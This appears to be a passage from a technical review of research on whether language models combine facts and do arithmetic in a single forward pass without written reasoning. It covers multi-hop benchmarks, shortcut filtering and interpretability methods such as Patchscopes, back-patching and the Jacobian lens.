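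Xu and colleagues also rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, which lets them compare graphs with different numbers of branches. Guessing here means picking at random among the nodes next to the start, so a model that hasn't learned to pick one of those nodes can score below 0. Their small transformer failed to learn this on graphs with ten branches. The formula can also correct too little for guessing, since a model that has ruled out two of four options without knowing the answer will guess right half the time.

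For open-ended questions, which have no fixed number of options, Balesni and colleagues used the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability. They compared the loss on the real answers with the loss after shuffling those answers among the questions. A model that has learned only which answers are common has the same loss on both, as happened when the invented facts came from separate documents. Loss can also show partial success that accuracy misses. When they put both facts in one document but separated them with facts about ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance while the loss stayed better than chance.

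### Detectable and reliable success

The number of steps a model can do depends on how often it has to succeed. Xu and colleagues count a model as able to plan at a given depth if its score is detectably above chance for at least one number of branches. They allow only a 1 in 100,000 probability of a false positive in each comparison, but a model can meet this standard without a high score. On a test with 1,000 two-option questions, about 57% correct would be enough, which is equivalent to knowing 14% of the answers and guessing the rest.

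The reported limit depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. If every step succeeds independently with the same probability, accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps, as *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) points out. A model with 90% accuracy per step would be right 81% of the time on two steps, 53% on six and 12% on twenty. Its reported limit would be two steps with a threshold of 80% and six with a threshold of 50%. If the model only had to beat a guessing rate of 5%, a large enough test could support a limit of at least twenty.

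The measured limit also depends on the success rate required. Greenblatt reports that Gemini 3 Pro, given filler tokens, answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Its limit is therefore three hops if detectable success is enough, and two if it must be right more often than not. Detectable success is enough to establish that a model can do the computation at all, but the success rate matters more if a task allows only one attempt.

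### When the format causes the failure

Forcing an immediate answer can also make a model perform below its ability. Greenblatt warns that his method for Gemini may have lowered its scores, because the model was not used to continuing a reply someone else had started. Counting every response that contains reasoning as wrong may lower the scores further, since Gemini might have answered some of those questions correctly without reasoning.

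Small changes to the prompt can affect accuracy as much as a real difference in ability. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to add two recalled numbers, with no worked examples in the prompt, it got 64.7% right. Repeating the question five times in the prompt raised this to 84.7%, and he does not know why it helped so much. Repetition often led Gemini 3 Pro to give invalid responses, so researchers can't assume one format will work for every model.

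Training can reveal abilities that no prompt has brought out. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the task did at least as well as putting worked examples in the prompt, in every language model where they could compare the two. OpenAI does not offer public fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues treat the model's result with worked examples as a lower bound on the planning depth it could learn.

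## Recalling and combining two facts in one pass

Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap in 2022 by testing GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-hop questions about celebrities and general knowledge. The larger models could recall more facts but were no better at combining two facts they could recall. Accuracy improved faster with size on single-hop questions than on two-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink.

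Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, found a possible reason by looking for each hop inside the network. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and his mother is Lula. To test whether a model had identified the singer, the researchers took the vector at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into scores for the next token, as the network does after its last layer. They checked whether the score for "Stevie" was higher than when the prompt mentioned the singer of "Thriller" instead.

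By chance, it would be higher half the time. At the layer with the strongest effect, it was higher for 71% of prompts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, 72% in the 13-billion version and 78% in the 70-billion version. To test the second hop, the researchers changed the vector slightly to raise the score for "Stevie" and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts in the same three versions, where chance is again 50%. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using his identity to find his mother, which could explain why the gap in GPT-3 did not shrink.

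These percentages don't measure accuracy, because a prediction can move in the right direction and still be wrong. The method can also miss reasoning that takes a different route through the network. Results varied a lot by question type. On average, both hops showed up for about 40% of prompts, against 25% by chance, but in the largest model the rate exceeded 64% for 12 of the 52 types.

Later measurements suggest that larger models do have a smaller gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the gap fell from 72% in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another family of open models, it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version of Llama 3 did no better than the 70-billion version.

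These averages cover four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two tasks test factual recall. In one, the model names the capital of the country where a park is located. In the other, it gives the year a book's author was born. The remaining two tasks are translating a word's opposite into Spanish and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

Even in the factual tasks, a smaller gap may only mean that the larger model has memorised more. A web page about a book often gives its author's dates, so a model could learn to link the title directly to the birth year. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not filter out such questions. In a similar task about films, they found no trace of the director inside a small Llama 3 model before it produced the director's birth year.

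### Questions whose start and answer never appear together

Press and colleagues tried to write questions that were unlikely to appear in training text, but they did not check the text itself. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) later searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for the 8,693 celebrity questions. For 85% of them, at least one document contained both the celebrity and the answer. This was true of all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of two-step reasoning when such a document exists, though the document doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut.

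The researchers built their own question set, SOCRATES, to avoid such overlaps. They illustrate the problem with a prompt about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" because Johansson is American, without working out that she was born in 1984.

Yang and colleagues generated about 100,000 prompts from pairs of well-known facts that people rarely mention together. They then searched six public text collections, containing 4.8 billion different documents, for the person or thing each prompt started from and for its answer, including alternative names for both. They dropped any prompt if a single document contained both, which left 7,232 prompts. Most companies keep their training text private, so public collections can only approximate it. As a further check, the researchers searched the web with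 Google, and the high scores on some types of question held up.

For each model, they also excluded prompts that it still answered correctly without the starting name and prompts where it wrote the bridge entity before the answer. Among the remaining prompts for which the model knew both single facts, they calculated how often it combined the two facts correctly.

They tested 41 models from nine families. The two best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored as follows:

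| Bridge entity | Prompts in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall, so it had the facts and understood the questions. Its low score on direct answers mostly reflects its difficulty with years, because 96% of the prompts have a year as the bridge entity. Questions about who won a prize, such as the Nobel Prize in Literature, in the year a person was born make up 62% of the set. The same models would have averaged much higher on a set with more questions about countries. However, the country scores are based on at most 166 prompts, most of them about the national anthem or numeric code of the country where a university is located.

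Yang and colleagues suspect that countries are easier because training text more often presents facts about a country together. Their filter doesn't rule this out, because it removes only documents that mention both a particular university and the anthem. A model may still have trained on many examples that go from a description of a country to its anthem.

Model size made only a modest difference. On prompts usable for both models in each pair, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Shortcuts had a larger effect. The average score was about three times as high on a similar mix of questions without the filters. Some of the questions that the filters removed may have involved real two-step reasoning, so shortcuts may not explain the whole difference.

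OLMo 7B's developers have published all of its training text in order, so the researchers could search it. They looked at 110 questions for which the model had known both facts at some point in training, had never seen the start and the answer together, and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point. In 12 of those cases, it had learned both facts before it first answered the combined question correctly. One would expect this order if the model was combining the facts, but the numbers are small.

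### One invented fact or two

Balesni and colleagues used invented facts, such as those about Russ and Hay, so they did not need to search training text. They made up 693 pairs of facts, each giving a person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For 450 pairs, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once directly. These examples gave the model a chance to learn to combine facts in general. For the other 243, the model saw only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased every question and answer in 30 ways, for a total of 68,580 training examples.

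Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts in training and did well on the test questions with a chain of thought, but none did better than chance when it had to answer directly. Practice at combining facts about 450 other couples had not taught them to do it for a new couple.

The results were different when Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. For instance, they taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no training document could have linked him with Hassan-Virtanen, so the model could only do better than guessing by combining the two facts.

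The researchers repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, such as people's favourite languages or countries of birth. On average, the model got more than 99% of the invented facts right, about 65% of the ordinary facts and roughly 20% of the two-hop questions. If its errors on the two hops were independent, it could recall both facts for about 64% of the questions and combined them in nearly a third of those cases. This shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can do two-hop reasoning in its activations, although this one failed most of the time.

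### Why two invented facts don't combine

The model may have failed because training stored the facts in the wrong order, with the birthplaces in earlier layers than the marriages. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only a block of layers above them on the birthplaces, then trained all layers on two-hop questions. The model's loss on the test questions improved slightly but stayed close to chance. Storage order was already an unlikely explanation for a complete failure, because random placement should have put about half the pairs in the right order. The test is imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, and the last stage could change any layer.

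The model might also fail at the first hop and never identify Hay. Balesni and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a training signal that rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally when it reached the end of "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the couples in the two-hop training questions but not for the couples in the test, and its direct answers did not improve. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether identifying the bridge entity would have been enough. The signal also did not reward the model for using the name in a second lookup.

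Fine-tuning on new facts can't be the whole explanation for the failure. Balesni and colleagues taught the facts through fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and models may store facts differently when they learn them in their original training. But in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim and colleagues report the same failure in small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For people whom the training text had never mentioned in a combined fact, one model got 97% of single-hop questions right but only about 1% of two-hop questions.

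Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the bridge entity is an output in the first fact and an input in the second. The model has to produce "Hay" when it learns who Russ is married to, but it reads "Hay" when it learns where Hay was born. The vector that makes the network produce a name may not work as a starting point for looking up another fact. Writing the name down solves this because the model then reads it like any other word.

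Experiments with small transformers support this idea. Zhang and colleagues built a looped version of their model that ran the same four layers twice, so that the layers that had learned to read an entity could also process the result of the first hop. The looped version could answer two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own, which the ordinary version never managed. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a method that keeps the architecture unchanged and adds training to map each bridge entity to itself. The added training contains no new facts or two-hop examples, yet the model can then answer two-hop questions of a kind it hasn't seen. If the two forms of the name had already matched, this training should have made little difference.

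The same explanation is less certain for large language models. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) points out that several controlled studies train a model to predict only the answer in each sentence, whereas language models learn to predict every token. The findings of those studies therefore may not apply to language models.

The mismatch could also explain why one invented fact is easier than two. In the experiment with Hassan-Virtanen, the bridge entity is Scala, which appeared many times in the model's original training data, both as the answer in some facts and as the start of others, so the model may have had a representation of Scala that worked in both roles. But the advantage could instead come from the second fact, that Odersky created Scala, being real. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, success depended on whether the second fact had appeared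 in two-hop training questions.

An experiment with an ordinary first fact and an invented second one could help decide between these explanations. For example, researchers could teach a model a made-up mascot for Scala, then ask it to name the mascot of the language that Odersky created. The model should sometimes succeed if the obstacle is an unfamiliar bridge entity, but fail if it needs practice with the second fact in particular. Balesni and colleagues used only ordinary second facts in their mixed experiment, so their results fit both explanations.

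### Longer chains and newer models

SOCRATES stops at two hops because Yang and colleagues thought that scores on longer chains might drop to zero. In other tests, models have answered questions with much longer chains, but it is unclear how many of the steps they actually carried out.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested two models on MQuAKE, a public set of questions with up to four hops. On questions for which Llama 3 8B knew every individual fact, it answered 59% correctly at two hops and 41% at both three and four. GPT-J 6B, a much older model, got 44%, 27% and 19%. If Llama had followed the chain one fact at a time, its accuracy should have dropped at the fourth hop. The paper also found that on four-hop questions, the final answer often became readable inside the network before the first bridge entity did. The test included questions whose start and answer appear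 together in training text, so the models may have recalled many answers without completing the chain.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on 967 four-hop questions, each with four answer choices. Answering directly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 45% right, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. With a chain of thought, all four scored between 71% and 73%. Correcting for guessing lowers the direct scores to between 27% and 41%.

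But these questions don't always require four steps in a row. One asks which political party was founded in the country of *Candida*'s author N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates. The author is George Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, N is 35 and the party is Fine Gael. A model can calculate N while it identifies the country, so the longest chain has only three steps. All four options are Irish parties, so a model that recognises them can skip identifying Shaw and his citizenship. The scores also depend on whether the companies' models did any hidden reasoning before they answered.

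Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used stricter chains in *ImplicitHop* and tested open models with reasoning switched off. They generated 200 questions for each length from one to six hops, using Wikidata facts such as who directed a film or founded a company. Each relation had only one correct answer, and they counted a question only if the model had correctly answered every single-hop question in the chain. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions, at most 12% of four-hop questions and 2–6% of six-hop questions.

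Accuracy fell faster than it would if each added hop were equally difficult. A two-hop question requires one connection between facts, and a four-hop question requires three. If a model that answers 64% of two-hop questions correctly had the same chance of making each connection, it would get 0.64³ = 26% of four-hop questions right. None of the three models got more than half of that. The later lookups may not leave enough layers for the rest of the chain, or the longer chains may contain more of the bridge entities that models find difficult.

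The two-hop scores may also overstate how well models reason. Detkov and colleagues removed chains with a direct Wikidata link between non-neighbouring entities, and chains in which one entity's name gave away a later one. This rules out some shortcuts, but not everything that training text might mention together. One of their questions is about the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and many texts about the film probably include Steven Spielberg's date of birth.

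The same models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and added 16 other chains that used the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop questions. Kimi got 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek was no better than chance at five hops, nor was Nemotron at six.

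A single pass can therefore make at least three lookups in a row, so the failures on two-hop questions from memory can't simply be due to a lack of layers. The number of layers may still limit how many facts a model can retrieve from its weights, since retrieving a fact may take more layers than finding a name in the prompt. The contrast also fits the idea of a mismatch between the bridge entity's two roles. In a prompt, the name appears as text at the start of the next fact, so the model can find that fact by matching names.

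With real names in the prompt, the models could also use memorized facts, and their accuracy at six hops rose to 36–71%. But real names may have let them rule out implausible answers, so some of the improvement may have come from guessing rather than longer chains of lookups.

Models often failed to combine two facts given in the prompt when a lookup had several possible results. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 nodes, with an average of three neighbours each, and asked them to name a node exactly two hops from a given start. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but a node two hops away only 9–40% of the time. A random choice would be right about one time in seven. To answer reliably, a model has to find the neighbours of a neighbour and rule out any that are also directly connected to the start.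 In the Wikidata chains, each fact leads to only one next entity.

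## What happens in the layers during a two-fact answer

Researchers can't tell from test scores alone whether a model that combines two facts looks them up one after the other. They have to examine the vectors inside the network. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues did this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) for prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

The two most important tokens in this prompt are "Imagine", where the network first has enough information to identify the performer, and "is", where it has to predict the answer. Since information can move only to later layers or later tokens, a network that takes the steps in order could identify John Lennon at "Imagine", pass the result to "is", and look up his spouse there in later layers.

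### Reading a name from a vector

Researchers often check whether a vector contains a piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input. For example, they could train a probe to predict performers from vectors collected on thousands of song titles, then test it on new titles. If it predicts the right performers, the vectors contain that information. But a probe needs training examples for each kind of information, and it may rely on patterns that the network itself doesn't use.

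Yang and colleagues used the logit lens on their "Superstition" prompts. This method needs no training because it turns a vector directly into scores for the next token. It often gives meaningless results in early layers, where the vectors are not yet in the form that the network's last step takes as input.

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that interprets a vector through text the model generates from it. They copied the vector at "Imagine" from one layer and inserted it into a second prompt in place of a dummy token, "x". The second prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and then ends with "x", so the model tends to continue with a description of whatever the inserted vector represents. They inserted each vector at every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time, which made 96 continuations per original layer in a 32-layer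 model. If any of these named John Lennon, the researchers counted him as readable at the layer the vector came from.

### From "Imagine" to "is"

The researchers tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. They first removed questions that a model could answer from only part of their wording. They then compared questions that a model got right with questions that it got wrong despite knowing both single facts. On average, the bridge entity first became readable at its own token, and the answer at the last token, in these layers:

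| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Answer, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at a lower average layer than the answer, as expected if the network takes the steps in order. The gap between the two averages doesn't measure how many layers a step takes, because the method didn't find both names in every question.

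Patchscopes could read the bridge entity for 46–75% of correctly answered questions, depending on the model, and the answer for 71–86%. The models had produced the answer every time, so Patchscopes must miss some information that the vectors contain. It may also have missed some bridge entities, or the models may have answered some questions without identifying one. Biran and colleagues expect that other routes exist besides the one they studied.

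To test whether the result passes from "Imagine" to "is", the researchers blocked attention between the two tokens in seven neighbouring layers at a time and checked whether the model stopped answering correctly. They also looked for the bridge entity's name at the last token. At least one of these methods detected a transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking attention is an imprecise test, however, because it cuts off all the information the last token would take from "Imagine", including information unrelated to Lennon.

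### A first hop that comes too late

A model that identifies Lennon too late may fail to name his wife because the layers that store the marriage have already run. The evidence from timing alone is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable three layers later when the model failed than when it answered correctly. The delay was smaller in three other models, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the model failed.

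Biran and colleagues therefore tested the explanation with a form of activation patching, in which researchers replace some of the activations in one run of a network with activations from another run and observe how the output changes. In their variant, which they call back-patching, both runs used the same prompt. They recorded a token's vector at a higher layer, then ran the prompt again and inserted the vector at a lower layer. The layers in between processed it a second time, as if the network were deeper. If the model had identified Lennon too late, this gave it another chance to use the layers that store facts about him.

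Back-patching at "Imagine" repaired 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model, and back-patching at "is" repaired 36–62%. In the largest model, LLaMA 3 70B, the rates were 57% and 58%. In LLaMA 2 13B, repairs at the last token were most common when a vector moved from the upper layers to the lower ones, which also fits the explanation because the vector then had plenty of layers left to pass through.

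These rates probably overstate how often a late first hop was the cause. A question counted as repaired if any combination of a higher and a lower layer produced the right answer, and there are 496 combinations in a 32-layer model and 3,160 in an 80-layer one. With so many attempts, some repairs may come from a disturbance that happens to favour the right answer. Questions that models had already answered correctly stayed correct in 100% of cases, but here too one successful combination was enough. Back-patching is also impractical for improving a model, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work for a given question.

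Still, rerunning the network's own layers corrected a third or more of the failures, with no new facts or further training. The model could often retrieve the missing fact, but only with another pass through its layers. Zhang and colleagues' looped transformer supports the same conclusion, since running its layers twice let it combine facts that the ordinary version could not.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

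Back-patching moves a whole vector at once, so it can't identify which concept in the vector made the difference. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed individual concepts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin".

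The researchers first built a replacement model that imitates Haiku's feed-forward parts with 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace which features strengthened which others and draw the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. They grouped related features by hand to make the graph legible.

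In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital city, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct association, so the model used this shortcut and two-step reasoning at the same time.

The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Haiku, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. Haiku then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

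In their most direct test of whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step, they replaced it with California. They identified the features for California in a matching prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. However, the California features may already have contained some information about "Sacramento" and pushed the model towards that word without a second lookup.

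Haiku's success on this one prompt is also weak evidence of how often models reason this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes. The graphs also leave out the part of the computation that produces the pattern of attention between tokens, because the method holds that pattern fixed.

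### Answers that appear before the bridge

Biran et al. and Lindsey et al. studied questions with two facts. With longer chains, Liu et al. sometimes found the opposite order, which they call layer-order inversion. They applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions for which GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B had correctly answered both the full question and each hop on its own. As before, they looked for the bridge entities at the last token of the starting entity's name and for the answer at the last token of the question.

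On two-hop questions, Llama's first bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the first bridge entity became readable at layer 5.6 and the answer at layer 4.2. Among questions where both names were readable at some point, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. If the network had to finish each lookup before starting the next, the answer should not become readable first.

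Liu and colleagues propose that the network doesn't have to work through the chain in order. In their account, the feed-forward parts of early layers recall many related things at once, some more strongly than others, and each new token adds clues about the answer. In the question about "Imagine", for example, the song title and the word "spouse" might make "Yoko Ono" more likely before the network has identified John Lennon. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out the information that fits the question. On this view, when a model seems to go through the hops in order, it is following only the most likely of several paths.

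This account could also explain why back-patching works. A vector from a deeper layer contains more information about the answer, so inserting it at a lower layer could strengthen an early guess without completing an unfinished lookup. Both explanations predict that back-patching will help, so the repair rates can't distinguish between them.

The evidence for a reversed order is less consistent than the figure of 70% suggests. On average, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity only in Llama's four-hop questions, while in GPT-J's it appeared about four layers after that entity. Patchscopes is also unreliable in the lowest layers, where the model may write about a random country or city that happens to match the name researchers are looking for. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of continuations most similar to the question, the answer's lead in Llama shrank from 1.4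 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter.

An early answer may also have little effect on the model's final answer. To test this, the researchers added noise to the starting entity and saved the disturbed activations. They then inserted these one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than disturbing the starting entity's token, especially for longer chains. Disturbing those layers at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect in Llama. Llama was the model in which the answer came first on average, so its early answer probably contributed less to the final one than the timing suggests.

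Some of the early answers may also be memorised associations, since MQuAKE doesn't rule these out. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to test models with around 70 billion parameters and do not claim that the reversed order is universal. Larger models might follow the chain more closely, but Patchscopes results from an 8-billion-parameter model can't show whether they do.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

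More recent experiments with larger models support the idea that the bridge entity matters. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested unstated intermediate steps in Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that some vectors in language models function like the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, which makes a small amount of information available to many mental processes at once.

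They find these vectors with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary and each layer, they calculate which change to a token's vector would make the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 text samples so that it reflects a general tendency to produce the word rather than the context of a single prompt. A vector that closely matches the resulting pattern for "spider" indicates that the model has a raised tendency to produce "spider", even if it never does.

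One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions a spider, but the lens showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each bridge entity with a random alternative of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to fit the new entity in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is much better evidence than the single Dallas example, but 50 prompts about familiar facts don't show how common such reasoning is in ordinary use.

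Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a swap works only because the new pattern already contains some of the answer. The "ant" pattern might contain a trace of "6", just as the California features might have contained a trace of "Sacramento". They compared swapping the bridge entity with swapping the answer itself at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If the bridge swap worked only through a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the network used the bridge entity before it had computed the answer.

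Opus 4.5 also seems to have completed three dependent steps in order on the arithmetic prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way up the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation. In earlier layers, however, all three numbers became more prominent together. The model may therefore also do some of the broad, simultaneous recall that Liu and colleagues describe, even if it reaches the results in sequence.

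The researchers deleted the ten strongest patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this over a wide range of layers in Sonnet 4.5 cut its accuracy on the two-hop prompts from almost perfect to nearly zero. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging a text's sentiment hardly changed. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

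Balesni and colleagues suggested that models may fail to combine invented facts because a vector that makes a network produce a name does not work as the starting point for another lookup. In these experiments, the lens finds patterns by their effect on the model's output, yet swapping them changed the result of the next lookup. Large models therefore seem to represent familiar things, such as spiders, in a way that works both for producing the name and for looking up another fact. They may lack such a representation for a name they have learned only from a few artificial documents.

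### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

Finding a bridge entity in a vector doesn't show that the network will use it. In the experiments by Biran and colleagues, the name was readable at its own token in 41–78% of the questions that models got wrong, close to the 46–75% for questions they got right. Many models had evidently identified someone like Lennon but failed to use that result to reach the right answer.

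The apparent order of the steps also depends on the reading tool. Gurnee and colleagues compared several lenses on a question with Mars as the bridge entity and "red" as the answer. The Jacobian lens showed "Mars" first and "red" later. The tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's final output from each layer, showed "red" from 38% of the way up and mostly did not show "Mars", because it had learned to anticipate the answer from early clues. Patchscopes has no such training, but it may also show an answer too early. The model continues to process the inserted vector in the second run, so it might complete a lookup there that the first run had not yet reached.

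Even an accurate probe may read mostly from parts of the vector that have little influence on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues built simple probes for bridge entities by averaging the vectors from prompts that implied the same entity and subtracting the average over all entities. They then split each probe into a part made of Jacobian lens patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone produced the intended answer for 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder produced the intended answer for 28%, and for 6% when the researchers kept later layers from rebuilding the lens patterns.

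A word that can be read from a model's layers can affect its output on one task but not on another. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in both tasks, so the researchers needed the swap to find out which task depended on it.

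Networks can also use information that a lens does not show. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. The lens showed no numbers until the researchers asked about the length, and swapping the numbers did not change where the model ended a line.

A successful swap is therefore good evidence that a concept influences an answer, but the network may have other routes to the same answer, such as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a test with questions such as "What is the capital of France?", Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers differently, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the patterns for the number words.

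## Arithmetic and maths problems answered immediately

Researchers can use arithmetic to test direct answers with little concern that a model has memorised them. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so training text can contain only a small share of their products. Each calculation also has exact intermediate results that researchers can look for inside the network.

### Products and carries

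To multiply 47 by 86, people usually start with four one-digit products: 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and 4 × 8 = 32. None of these depends on another, so a network could compute all four at the same time. It could then add them by column, also in parallel, to get 42 units, 24 + 56 = 80 tens and 32 hundreds.

The carries do. The 42 units leave a 2 and carry 4 into the tens. That makes 84 tens, which leave a 4 and carry 8. That makes 40 hundreds, which leave a 0 and carry 4 into the thousands, so the answer is 4,042. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give a general form of this procedure, which amounts to

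tₖ = sₖ + ⌊tₖ₋₁ / 10⌋ and cₖ = tₖ mod 10

where k counts the columns from the right, sₖ is the sum of the products in column k, tₖ is that sum plus the carry, and cₖ is the digit that goes into the answer. The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. Each total needs the one before it, which looks like a chain of serial steps about as long as the answer.

A network can often shorten this chain. In the example, the units column contains a single product, which is at most 81, so it carries at most 8. The tens column therefore comes to between 80 and 88 and carries 8 whatever the units carry, so the network can calculate the hundreds without working out the units first. When the incoming carry does matter, a network can work out the result for every possible carry in advance and select the right one later. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application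 to Integer Multiplication* (2026) concludes that the long chain comes from how people lay out the calculation, not from multiplication itself. With a better layout, 321 parameters were enough to encode a rule that works for numbers of any length, though a language model wouldn't necessarily find such a rule in training.

The order of the digits also matters. Carries run from right to left, but people write numbers from left to right, so a model must work out the first digit before it has written any of the others. Many training experiments reverse the digits. The model then writes the easiest digit first and gets a new forward pass for each of the others, so the results describe several passes rather than one.

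### GPT-4's failures

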